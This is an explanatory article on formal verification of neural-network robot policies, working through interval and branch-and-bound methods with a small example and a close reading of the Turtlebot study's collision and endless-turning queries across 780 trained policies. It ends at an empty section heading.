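# Formal verification of learned policies for robot navigation and manipulation

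## What is checked when a robot's policy is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers developed it for circuits and software, where tests can miss a case in which the system fails. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, including the small networks that steer some robots. A robot's policy is the network that turns the robot's current sensor readings into its next action. Verifying a policy means proving that, for every possible reading in a region, the policy will not pick an action the designer has forbidden.

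A requirement can be verified only if it can be written in mathematics. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give the example of an animal classifier. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Requirements on a robot are often easier to write mathematically. For example, "Do not drive forward when an obstacle stands directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities on distances and the network's outputs.

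### From sensor readings to an action

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses the Turtlebot 3, a fairly cheap wheeled robot common in research. In this set-up, the robot's lidar measures the distance to the nearest object along each of seven laser beams, which are 30° apart and cover the half-circle ahead out to one metre. The robot's task is mapless navigation, which means it must reach a target without a map, using only these local readings and the target's relative position.

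At each step, the policy takes nine numbers as input: the seven distances, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. These pass through two layers of 16 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The policy outputs three scores, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score, reads its sensors again and repeats the process.

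Amir and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network's weights by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their simulator gave a reward for each step that brought the robot closer to the target, a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for hitting something. The penalty discourages collisions but does not rule them out, because a policy that collides very occasionally can still collect nearly all the available reward.

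A good test record does not prove that a policy will never fail. A policy that fails on one journey in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 test journeys without a failure. A policy's actions also shape the distribution of its inputs, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses, so test journeys are not an even sample of what could happen. If a policy happened to avoid tight corners during testing, the tests do not show how it behaves in them.

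Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that succeeded at least 96 percent of the time in training. A verifier then found that 752 of them would, for some possible set of sensor readings, drive into an obstacle while another direction was open. A policy fails this check if even one such set of readings exists in the region, however rarely a robot would meet it, so the result does not mean that the 752 policies would crash often.

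### Properties, queries and answers

A property pairs a precondition on the network's inputs with a requirement on its outputs. For a collision property, the precondition might be that the front beam detects something very close, the beams to one side detect free space, and the robot has not yet reached the target. The requirement is that "forward" does not get the highest score.

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the precondition and the negation of the requirement, and searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the network violate the requirement. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists, along with the input as a counterexample. It returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if no such input exists in the region searched, which proves that the requirement holds throughout that region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no program can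 prove this by trying them one at a time.

### A worked example

A hypothetical robot has two inputs, the distance *d* in metres to the object ahead and the distance *g* to the goal. Its policy has two ReLU units and chooses between two actions.

forward score = 0.5 · ReLU(*d* − 0.15) + 0.2 · ReLU(*g* − *d*)

turn score = 0.15

The obstacle unit is ReLU(*d* − 0.15), and the goal unit is ReLU(*g* − *d*). If a forward step is unsafe whenever the front reading is 0.185 or less, and the sensor never reads below 0.135, then the precondition is *d* in [0.135, 0.185] and *g* in [0.2, 1]. The forward score must stay below the turn score, so the verifier searches that box for a pair (*d*, *g*) with a forward score of at least 0.15.

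One such pair is *d* = 0.185 and *g* = 1, where the obstacle unit outputs 0.035 and the goal unit 0.815. The forward score is then 0.5 · 0.035 + 0.2 · 0.815 = 0.0175 + 0.163 = 0.1805. The answer is SAT, and anyone can check the counterexample by hand. The fault is that a distant goal alone adds 0.163 to the forward score, which exceeds the turn score whatever the obstacle unit outputs.

A narrower precondition covers only goals no farther than 0.8. The least computationally demanding way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound on each value through the network.

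- The quantity *d* − 0.15 lies in [−0.015, 0.035], so the obstacle unit outputs something in [0, 0.035].
- The quantity *g* − *d* lies between 0.2 − 0.185 = 0.015 and 0.8 − 0.135 = 0.665. It is never negative, so the goal unit outputs something in [0.015, 0.665].
- The forward score is therefore at most 0.5 · 0.035 + 0.2 · 0.665 = 0.0175 + 0.133 = 0.1505.

The calculated upper bound exceeds 0.15 by 0.0005, so it does not establish whether the true maximum does. The true maximum may be lower, because the calculation used *d* = 0.185 in the obstacle unit and *d* = 0.135 in the goal unit, and a single reading cannot have both values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, a survey (Landers and Doryab, 2023), identifies this loss of dependencies as the main weakness of intervals.

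Splitting on the obstacle unit resolves this. When *d* ≤ 0.15, the unit outputs zero and the forward score is 0.2 · (*g* − *d*), which is at most 0.2 · (0.8 − 0.135) = 0.133. When *d* ≥ 0.15, the unit outputs *d* − 0.15 and the forward score is the linear function 0.3*d* + 0.2*g* − 0.075, which reaches its maximum of 0.1405 at *d* = 0.185 and *g* = 0.8. The two cases cover the whole box and the score stays under 0.15 in both, so the answer is UNSAT.

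| Part of the box (*g* ≤ 0.8) | Method | Highest forward score allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | plain intervals | 0.1505 | undecided |
| *d* ≤ 0.15 | obstacle unit off | 0.133 | safe |
| *d* ≥ 0.15 | obstacle unit on, plain intervals | 0.1475 | safe |
| *d* ≥ 0.15 | obstacle unit on, exact linear maximum | 0.1405 | safe |

How much precision a proof needs depends on how close the network comes to breaking the rule. Plain intervals would have sufficed for goals nearer than 0.7975. Intervals after the split work up to 0.8125, and the exact linear calculation up to 0.8475, beyond which real violations begin. (This forward score happens to be convex, so checking the four corners of the box would also have settled it. Deeper networks with weights of mixed sign offer no such shortcut.)

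### How real verifiers split and bound

Verifiers for real policies do the same thing many more times. Bollig writes each ReLU, with incoming sum *z* and output *y*, as a choice between two sets of linear constraints, either *z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0, or *z* > 0 and *y* = *z*. Once a verifier has fixed one alternative for every unit, the network becomes a single linear function, and linear programming settles the question quickly. But a network with *n* ReLU units has up to 2^*n* combinations of alternatives, or about 4.3 billion for the Turtlebot's 32 units.

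*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier can usually avoid most of this work. The program extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, by letting ReLU constraints fail temporarily, repairing them as it goes and splitting on a unit only when repair does not succeed. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. Marabou, the verifier Amir and colleagues used on the Turtlebot, extends Reluplex.

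Most verifiers now use branch and bound, which *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes as a bounding method plus a branching method. The bounding method computes a guaranteed limit on how bad the output can get in some part of the problem. If that limit is safe, the verifier discards the part. If the verifier finds a concrete input that violates the property, it stops and reports SAT. Otherwise it branches, usually by picking a ReLU unit whose input could still have either sign and treating the two signs as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. The goal unit in the worked example never needed a split because its input was positive throughout the box.

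The order of splitting affects speed considerably. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced a rule that estimates how much splitting each undecided unit would improve the bound.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Over the example's range of *d*, the line 0.7 · (*d* − 0.135) never falls below the obstacle unit's output. Replacing the unit with that line limits the forward score to 0.15*d* + 0.2*g* − 0.04725, which is at most 0.1405 over this range when *g* ≤ 0.8. Because *d* now appears only once, the bound cannot use two different values for it, and one pass is enough for the proof. α,β-CROWN is built around linear bounds like this one, which graphics processors compute very fast. It took first place in the field's annual competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks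 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the units, for example by halving the range of *d*. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) compares the two methods. Input splitting works with any kind of unit but becomes inefficient when the network has many inputs. Unit splitting handles many inputs better, but it guarantees a definite answer only for piecewise linear units such as ReLU. For smooth units such as tanh, it only tightens the bounds.

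### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. Plain interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Its upper limit of 0.1505 was correct but did not settle whether the property held. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete because, in the worst case, it splits the problem into single linear pieces and solves each one exactly.

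Attack methods, which follow the network's gradient towards a bad output, are incomplete in a different way, because they can find violations but can't show that none exist. When Amir and colleagues ran such attacks on their collision properties, the attacks found 1,421 violations, missing about a third of the 2,126 that the complete verifier had found.

Complete verification can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. To prove hardness, they translated into a network the puzzle of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses, each joining three variables with "or". *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives building blocks for such a translation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃) equals 1 when any of the three variables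 is true and 0 when all are false. For *x* between 0 and 1, the expression ε − *x* + ReLU(2*x* − 1) is non-negative only when *x* is within ε of 0 or 1, so requiring it to be non-negative forces a continuous input to act like a truth value. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution be quick to check. The same paper notes a problem in the 2017 argument for this and replaces it with another, which is to guess which ReLU units are on and then solve a linear program.

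*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard in the worst case even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But Marabou usually answered the Turtlebot's collision queries within seconds. In practice a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and a query that hits the limit gets no answer.

A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT one, because it takes only one run of the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer depends on the verifier being correct, unless the verifier also writes out a proof that can be checked independently. When two tools disagree, the competition organisers therefore accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it provides a valid counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

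Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so even a correct algorithm's verdict may not hold for the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's UNSAT. In the worked example, a precondition that allowed goals up to exactly 0.8475 would put the highest forward score at exactly 0.15, and rounding could then decide the verdict.

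### One decision, several decisions, a whole drive

The proof in the worked example shows that no reading in the box makes the policy choose "forward". This is a single-step property, so it doesn't cover what happens after that step. It would also hold for a robot that turns on the spot forever, or for one that drives forward from a reading of 0.19 with a stride long enough to hit the wall. A later section covers the conditions under which safe single steps make the whole journey safe.

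A verifier can also check several consecutive decisions in one query by including a copy of the network for each, with constraints that tie each copy's inputs to the previous copy's action. Those constraints are hard to write without a map, since an obstacle seen at one step must not vanish at the next. Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by making the robot's turning angle equal to the angle between its beams. After a 30° turn, six of the seven readings shift by one position and only one is new. This let them check whether a robot could turn back and forth without ever moving on.

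Such a proof or counterexample covers only the number of steps and the kinds of movement written into the query, and the computation needed grows steeply with the number of steps. Landers and Doryab put the worst case for an *n*-unit network at 2^(*t*·*n*) combinations for *t* decisions, compared with 2^*n* for one. Queries that link twelve decisions of the Turtlebot's policy involve 384 ReLU units. They usually ran for a few hours, and some reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

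A closed-loop property concerns how the policy, the robot and its surroundings interact over time. To prove one, researchers need a set of starting states, equations for how the robot moves, and a description of the obstacles. The usual tool is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from the starting set. If the computed set contains no collision states, the robot cannot collide from any of those starting states during the period analyzed. The computed set is normally larger than the set of states the robot can actually reach, and the excess tends to grow with each time step, so the analysis of a long drive can be inconclusive even when the robot is safe.

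These proofs differ in how much they assume about the physical world, so the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in the model or simulator and in the physical world, affects them differently. Any error in the equations of motion carries over into a closed-loop proof. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find that set-propagation reachability methods need highly accurate, deterministic models. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. A single-step proof uses no equations of motion, and it covers the same network that runs on the robot. But the number 0.185 in the worked example still depends on assumptions about how far the robot travels in one step and how accurately its lidar measures. If the wheels slip or the lidar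 beam misses a chair leg, the robot can hit the chair even though the theorem is true.

### How the field now divides the methods

Marzari and colleagues classify the methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or several, and how strong a guarantee they give. Formal methods cover every input in the region. Probabilistic methods bound or estimate how likely an unsafe action is, so they can handle larger networks but leave some chance of error. The step-wise class corresponds to the single-step properties described above. The multi-step class concerns trajectories and includes reachability analysis and certificates such as barrier functions. A barrier function is a function of the robot's state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states, and it constrains the allowed actions. Amir and colleagues' linked queries fall between the two classes because they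 span several decisions but encode only one kind of motion, turning on the spot.

The survey puts methods that compute all the violating inputs, instead of returning one, in a separate group. In the worked example with goals up to 1, the violating inputs fill about 15 percent of the box, in a strip along the far-goal edge. The strip is more useful to a designer than the single point (0.185, 1) because it shows where to retrain or override the policy. Finding the exact region is harder than finding one counterexample. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5 percent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent.

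The classes differ greatly in maturity. Off-the-shelf verifiers handle step-wise queries directly, and the survey's speed comparison covers only step-wise methods and methods that map unsafe regions. Only three entries in its table of methods are multi-step, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for comparing them.

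## A wheeled robot: collisions and endless turning as solver queries

Amir and colleagues released their Turtlebot study in 2022 and presented it at the TACAS verification conference in 2023. They checked every policy with six solver queries, three about collisions and three about turning in place endlessly. The queries are short enough to write out in full, so a reader can see which situations a proof about this robot does and does not cover.

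### The robot and its reward

The robot's base measures 138 mm by 178 mm. Its motors accept any forward speed and any turning speed, but Amir and colleagues limit the robot to three moves: a 5 cm step forward, a 30° left turn on the spot, and a 30° right turn on the spot.

The network's nine inputs are scaled from 0 to 1. Inputs *x*₀ to *x*₆ are the lidar distances from the far-left beam to the far-right one, so *x*₃ is the distance straight ahead. A lidar value of 0.185 means 185 mm. Input *x*₇ is the angle to the target, with the range 0 to 1 covering a full circle, and *x*₈ is the distance to the target. With two layers of 16 units and three outputs, the policy has only 483 trainable parameters.

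During training, the robot collected this reward at each step *t*:

- *R*ₜ = 1 if the robot reached the target
- *R*ₜ = −1 if it hit something
- *R*ₜ = 3 · (*dist*ₜ₋₁ − *dist*ₜ) − 0.001 otherwise, where *dist*ₜ is the distance to the target

If distances are in metres, a forward step straight at the target earns 3 · 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.149, and a turn on the spot loses 0.001. The training algorithms multiply a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a robot that turned forever would lose 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1 in total, a tenth of the penalty for one collision. It would also miss the reward for arriving, so trained policies usually head for the target. But in situations that were rare in training, the reward function does little to discourage endless turning.

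Small choices in the reward can also teach a robot to collide. Amir and colleagues adapted their network from a Turtlebot policy in Marchesini and Farinelli's *Discrete Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mapless Navigation* (2020). Marchesini and Farinelli at first counted a target as reached when the robot was within 40 cm of it. The trained robots steered correctly towards the goal but ignored obstacles close to it and hit them. The final threshold was 15 cm.

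### Three collision queries

A turn leaves the robot where it is, so only a forward step can cause a collision. The query that Amir and colleagues call FORWARD COLLISION asks the verifier for an input that satisfies all of these conditions:

- *x*₃ lies in [0.135, 0.185], so there is an obstacle directly ahead
- *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₄, *x*₅ and *x*₆ each lie in [0.2, 1], so the other six beams find free space
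- *x*₇ lies in [0, 1], so the target can be in any direction
- *x*₈ lies in [0.2, 1], so the robot has not yet arrived
- the forward score is higher than the left score and higher than the right score

The numbers come from the robot's dimensions. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the body keeps obstacles some distance from the sensor, and Amir and colleagues set the smallest possible reading at 0.135. Adding one 5 cm step gives 0.185, which they describe as the shortest distance from which the robot can step forward and still turn without hitting the obstacle. They write that a robot that breaks the property collides within two steps. They chose 0.2 for the other beams to leave enough room for every action, so the robot in the query can always turn away.

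In the LEFT COLLISION query, the beam 30° to the left of centre, *x*₂, lies in [0.135, 0.185] instead of *x*₃. The *x*₃ beam now detects free space, like the others. RIGHT COLLISION does the same with *x*₄. Both queries are needed because the robot can hit an obstacle slightly to one side that the front beam misses.

The threshold of 0.185 is a little strict for the side beams. A small obstacle 0.185 away and 30° to the left is 0.160 ahead of the sensor and 0.0925 to the side. After a forward step it is 0.110 ahead and 0.144 from the sensor, which is outside the 0.135 limit. A violation at the far end of the range may therefore be a near miss. At this angle, a forward step brings the obstacle inside the limit only if it starts closer than about 0.176.

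A more important gap concerns flat walls. If the robot squarely faces a wall at distance *d*, the beams 30° to either side reach it after *d* / cos 30°, about 1.155 · *d*, so their readings fall below 0.2 when *d* is less than 0.173. FORWARD COLLISION then no longer applies because it requires both of these readings to be at least 0.2, and the side queries don't apply because they require the front reading to be at least 0.2. As printed, the three queries cover a wall straight ahead at distances between 0.173 and 0.185 but omit it between 0.135 and 0.173.

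The robot can reach the omitted positions by a move the properties allow, such as a step from 0.20 to 0.15. It could still turn there, because the corners of its base are only about 113 mm from the centre. The restriction makes the robot's behaviour in every counterexample hard to justify, since it drove at the obstacle despite having free space on all six other beams. But it also means that an UNSAT answer to all three queries does not cover a robot close to a wall or in a tight corner.

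### Linking decisions without a map

A robot that never moves never collides, so the robot must also be required to reach its target. Corsi, a co-author of the Turtlebot study, separates these two kinds of requirement in his doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a single run in which something bad happens refutes it. A liveness property, such as reaching the target, requires that something good eventually happens. A run that has not reached the target after 1,000 steps does not refute this property, because the robot might arrive at step 1,001. But if a deterministic system returns to an earlier state without having reached the target, it will repeat the same steps forever, which does refute the property.

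Searching for a loop requires linked copies of the network. Corsi illustrates this with a network that reads a counter and decides whether to raise or lower it by one. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and we want to know whether it can pass 3 within four decisions. The query joins four copies of the network with constraints such as "if the first copy scores 'raise' higher than 'lower', the second copy's input equals the first copy's input plus 1". The verifier then searches for a run through all four copies that ends above 3.

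On a robot, the constraints between copies are harder to write because the verifier can only use linear ones, and most robot movement is not linear. Corsi discusses one remedy, a looser linear description that allows every movement the robot can make, along with some it can't. An UNSAT answer remains valid under this description because the verifier has ruled out more than it needed to. But a SAT answer may describe a sequence that no real robot could follow, so someone has to check it.

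Forward steps pose another problem in mapless navigation. After the robot moves 5 cm, each slanted beam hits a different point on the surroundings, so the new reading depends on the shapes of objects between the old beams, which the robot has never measured.

Turning on the spot avoids this difficulty if the turning angle equals the angle between the beams. Suppose the seven readings, from left to right, are 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. After a 30° turn to the right, each beam except the rightmost points where the beam to its right pointed before. The new readings are 0.4, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and an unknown value for the rightmost beam.

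This is the sliding window. For a right turn, the query contains the constraints *x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ₊₁(*t*) for *i* from 0 to 5, and it leaves *x*₆(*t* + 1) free. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to the target changes by 30° out of 360°, or 1/12. All of these constraints are linear and exact, so the verifier needs no looser description of the movement. The one unknown reading causes no spurious answers either, because without a map any distance is possible there. (The appendix prints the equation for the two-step query without the shift in time. Taken literally, that version would force all seven readings to be equal, but the explanation in the main text makes the intended form clear.)

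### Turning on the spot without end

The ALTERNATING LOOP query uses two copies of the network to search for readings on which the policy turns right and then, on the shifted readings, turns left. The left turn returns the robot to its original heading, where it gets the same nine readings as before. A deterministic policy then turns right again, and the robot swings back and forth forever. The query also covers loops that begin with a left turn, since they too contain a right turn followed by a left one.

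The LEFT CYCLE and RIGHT CYCLE queries use 12 copies because 12 turns of 30° make a full circle. The solver checks whether the policy can choose the same turn 12 times in a row and return the robot to its starting position, where it would begin the same circle again.

The sliding window reduces the number of independent inputs in these queries. Two separate decisions would have 18 inputs, but the linked pair has only ten independent ones (eight distances, plus the target's angle and distance). Twelve separate decisions would have 108, but the linked cycle has only 14, because a robot that turns through a full circle measures only 12 different directions. The two-step queries usually finished within minutes, compared with hours for the 12-step ones, because each copy of the network still adds 32 ReLU units.

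These three queries catch every way the robot can get stuck turning on the spot, provided that each turn is exactly 30° and nothing around the robot moves. While the robot turns on the spot, its readings depend only on which of 12 headings it faces, so the policy always makes the same choice at the same heading. If the robot never changes direction, it completes a cycle. If it does change direction, for example by turning left after a right turn, it returns to its previous heading, turns right again, and keeps alternating. A longer pattern, such as two rights followed by two lefts, can't repeat, because it would require different choices at the same heading.

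The preconditions narrow this coverage by requiring every reading in every copy to be at least 0.2. The robot therefore always has room to step forward, so any loop the verifier finds is clearly bad behaviour. But the queries leave out a robot that gets stuck turning beside an obstacle less than 20 cm away, which is a natural place for this to happen. As printed, the alternating query also leaves out about one in twelve target directions, because it doesn't allow the angle to wrap from 1 to 0. The 12-step queries don't have this gap, since any full cycle passes through a heading from which the angle can run from 0 to 1 without wrapping. None of the queries covers a robot that keeps circling a table.

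A loop of this kind can be fragile. Corsi shows a simulated Turtlebot that alternates endlessly between turning right and left. In an almost identical scene, an extra obstacle 30° to the robot's left changes one reading, and the robot escapes and reaches its target. In a real building, a passing person or a noisy measurement might also break the loop.

Temporary back-and-forth turning, however, was common. Policies that Corsi trained without any rule against it turned back and forth about 13 times per episode. When he added a training penalty for this and two other wasteful behaviours, it almost disappeared, and the success rate rose from about 87 to about 95 percent. These figures come from simulated episodes, so a policy could score well and still have a loop somewhere in its input region, which only the query would reveal.

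### The slack margin

Amir and colleagues trained their policies with three algorithms. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce and proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead adjust the probability of each action directly. The three kinds of network produce scores on very different scales, so a gap of 0.1 between two actions' scores may be large for one network and negligible for another.

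To compare them, Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden action won by more than a slack margin, γ. They set γ separately for each algorithm, as the 75th percentile of the gap between the two highest scores across about 4,000 decisions from 100 episodes. For queries that link several decisions, they divided γ by the number of decisions, reasoning that each extra step already makes a violation harder to find.

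| Query | Decisions | DDQN margin | Reinforce margin | PPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three collision queries | 1 | 0.042 | 1.904 | 4.821 |
| Alternating loop | 2 | 0.021 | 0.952 | 2.411 |
| Left and right cycles | 12 | 0.0035 | 0.159 | 0.402 |

The appendix lists the postcondition without a margin, as *y*₀ > *y*₁ and *y*₀ > *y*₂, where *y*₀ is the forward score. Elsewhere, the appendix states that the queries did include the margins, and refers readers to the code that Amir and colleagues published for the original encodings. Following their general definition, the collision condition becomes *y*₀ > *y*₁ + γ and *y*₀ > *y*₂ + γ.

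The margin changes what an UNSAT answer proves. In the two-input example with goals up to 1, the highest forward score in the box is 0.1805 against a turn score of 0.15, so forward never leads by more than 0.0305. With a margin of 0.05, the verifier would correctly answer UNSAT. But the robot takes the action with the highest score, however small the lead, so it would still drive forward in about 15 percent of the box, including at *d* = 0.185 and *g* = 1.

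The study's margins are large by the policies' own standards. A collision counts only if the lead for "forward" exceeds γ, which by construction only a quarter of a policy's ordinary decisions do. If the scores are converted to probabilities with the usual softmax function, PPO's margin of 4.821 makes forward about 124 times as likely as the alternative, so a counted violation has a forward probability above 98 percent. For Reinforce, the threshold is 77 percent.

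Even with the margin γ, every SAT answer is a real violation, and a particularly clear one. The 752 policies that failed a collision query would also have failed without the margin, and some of the remaining 28 might have failed too. An UNSAT answer is weaker than "never select forward", because violations up to the size of γ may remain.

This is a reasonable choice for comparing training algorithms, which was its purpose, although the comparison then depends partly on the percentile chosen. Someone who wants to deploy one particular policy doesn't need it and can set γ to zero. A slightly negative margin could even make sense. It would require "forward" to trail at least one other action by a small amount, which would leave room for rounding differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the robot's.

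### What Amir and colleagues simplified

Corsi calls the approach "design for verification", which means shaping the robot's controller so that a verifier can handle it. A comparison with Marchesini and Farinelli's 2020 policy shows how much shaping this took. Their Turtlebot drove at a constant 0.15 metres per second and chose among five turning speeds, from 90° per second left to 90° per second right. It had 13 beams, 15° apart, and made 20 decisions per second. In one decision it moved 7.5 mm and turned by at most 4.5°, less than a third of the gap between beams. A sliding window would have been impossible because no beam lined up with its neighbour's previous direction after a decision, and the robot moved forward as it turned.

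Changing to seven beams, turns on the spot and three actions removed both obstacles. Amir and colleagues report that the simpler policies earned rewards similar to those of the five-action version. They also stress that matching the angles does not cause the endless loops, which can occur with other angles. The older robot couldn't turn on the spot, but at full turning speed it could circle for just as long, with a radius of about 10 cm. The redesign made such behaviour easier to detect.

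Amir and colleagues also used a smaller network. They tried several sizes and kept the smallest that performed as well as the best, which had two layers of 16 units. Their appendix gives 64 units per layer for the older network, so the total fell from 128 units to 32, or from 1,536 to 384 across 12 linked decisions. Corsi's thesis describes the older network as having 64 hidden units in total, which would halve both of the older figures. Either way, the reduction matters a great deal because the worst-case number of cases doubles with every unit.

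The last simplification concerns Reinforce and PPO policies, which choose actions at random during training, according to learned probabilities. Amir and colleagues treated the trained policies as deterministic, always taking the highest-scoring action. The loop queries required this because a robot that chooses at random will not repeat itself exactly. With the PPO margin of 0.402 for a cycle, the softmax probability of the repeated turn could be as low as 43 percent at each step. A robot that sampled its actions at that probability would complete the 12-turn circle about 4 times in 100,000.

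For collisions, the deterministic simplification can instead miss violations. Even if a proof shows that "forward" never has the highest score, a robot that samples its actions can still choose it, and could do so almost half the time if "forward" scores only slightly below the best turn. The proofs therefore apply only to a robot that runs the deterministic version. Amir and colleagues note that for stochastic policies their method can detect that a violation is possible but not how likely it is.

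## Choosing among 780 trained policies

In deep reinforcement learning, a random seed determines the network's starting weights and the situations the robot meets while it learns, so running the same code with different seeds gives different policies. A designer usually ends up with a pool of candidates and has to choose one to deploy. This choice is called policy selection, and it was the main use Amir and colleagues had in mind for their six queries.

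The 780 policies came from three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), each run from 52 seeds. Each run contributed five policies, saved after different amounts of training, for 260 per algorithm. All of them had met the 96 percent success threshold, so success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another. Each policy required six verification queries, or 4,680 in total, and Marabou was limited to 12 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory per query.

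### What the queries found

The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, that violate each property.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1 unanswered) |
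| Left cycle | 56 (127 unanswered) | 5 (70 unanswered) | 26 (36 unanswered) |
| Right cycle | 56 (143 unanswered) | 120 (43 unanswered) | 30 (32 unanswered) |
| At least one of the six | 260 | 260 | 258 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violate a collision property, and 26 of the remaining 28 violate a loop property. The two that pass the whole filter were both trained with PPO. A timeout doesn't count as a violation, so a policy could in principle pass with a cycle query that Marabou never finished. A policy is proved to satisfy all six properties only if all six answers are UNSAT, and Amir and colleagues don't list the individual answers for these two.

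Policies tend to satisfy the three collision properties together. If the properties were independent, about 3 of the 260 PPO policies would satisfy all three, but 24 do. Some networks have apparently learned something general about avoiding collisions. The 24 successes are not independent, though. Each training run produced five policies, so the 24 could come from as few as five runs.

PPO did not outperform Reinforce on every property. Alternating loops appeared in 82 percent of PPO policies, against 56 percent of Reinforce policies. Of the 125 Reinforce policies with a full cycle, 120 cycle to the right. Chance is an unlikely explanation because those 120 policies come from at least 24 separate runs, and the reward function treats left and right alike. Something in the training set-up may favour one side, but Amir and colleagues do not identify a cause.

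The cycle results are the least certain. Marabou reached the time limit on 9.6 percent of all queries, or about 450, all of them 12-step cycle queries. These made up 29 percent of the cycle queries and used about 5,400 hours of computing without producing an answer. Amir and colleagues excluded them when calculating how often policies enter a cycle, and found rates of 44.8 percent for DDQN, 30.7 percent for Reinforce and 12.4 percent for PPO.

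If every unanswered query were UNSAT, the violation rates would be 22 percent for DDQN, 24 percent for Reinforce and 11 percent for PPO. If every one were SAT, they would be 73, 46 and 24 percent. PPO's rate would be lower than Reinforce's even if all of PPO's unanswered queries were SAT and all of Reinforce's were UNSAT, but only by a single query. DDQN's range is too wide to rank it. The true rates are probably nearer the low end, because a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation but must finish the whole search to prove there is none.

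### How close a policy will drive to an obstacle

A policy that never picked "forward" would satisfy all three collision properties, though the loop queries should catch this case. A policy can also be much too cautious without getting stuck. Amir and colleagues noticed that their safe policies differed greatly in caution. Some took short paths close to obstacles, and others took long detours.

The bravery score measures the difference between policies. It is the inverse of the shortest distance to an obstacle at which a policy will still drive forward. Each query describes a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on its other beams, and Marabou searches for an input on which the policy picks "forward". A binary search finds the shortest distance by varying the bound on the front reading, which sets how near the obstacle can be. The search covers 0.18 to 1 metre with a precision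 of 0.01, which takes about seven halvings, and almost all the searches finished within minutes.

For the two remaining policies, the distances were 0.42 and 0.88 metres. The difference matters when the target is near an obstacle. Suppose the target is half a metre in front of a wall and the robot approaches head-on. The 0.88-metre policy takes its last forward step from just beyond that distance and stops about 0.83 metres from the wall, a third of a metre short of the target. It can reach the target only by approaching from another direction. Amir and colleagues therefore prefer the 0.42-metre policy.

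Even the less cautious of the two surviving policies keeps well clear of obstacles. The collision query forbids driving forward only at readings of 0.185 or less, but this policy stops driving forward at 0.42. With only two survivors, it is hard to tell whether the filter favours cautious policies in general, but it would not be surprising, because a policy that rarely approaches obstacles has fewer ways to fail.

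The score also reflects the shortest distance at which a policy chooses "forward", which may not be typical of its behaviour. One input that produces "forward" at 0.43 metres is enough to set the score, even if the policy turns away in almost every other situation at that range. The 0.42 figure proves that the policy will not go forward from any closer in the situations covered. It doesn't show that the policy usually gets that close, and Amir and colleagues report no path lengths for the two surviving policies that would show whether it does.

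### Properties gained and lost during training

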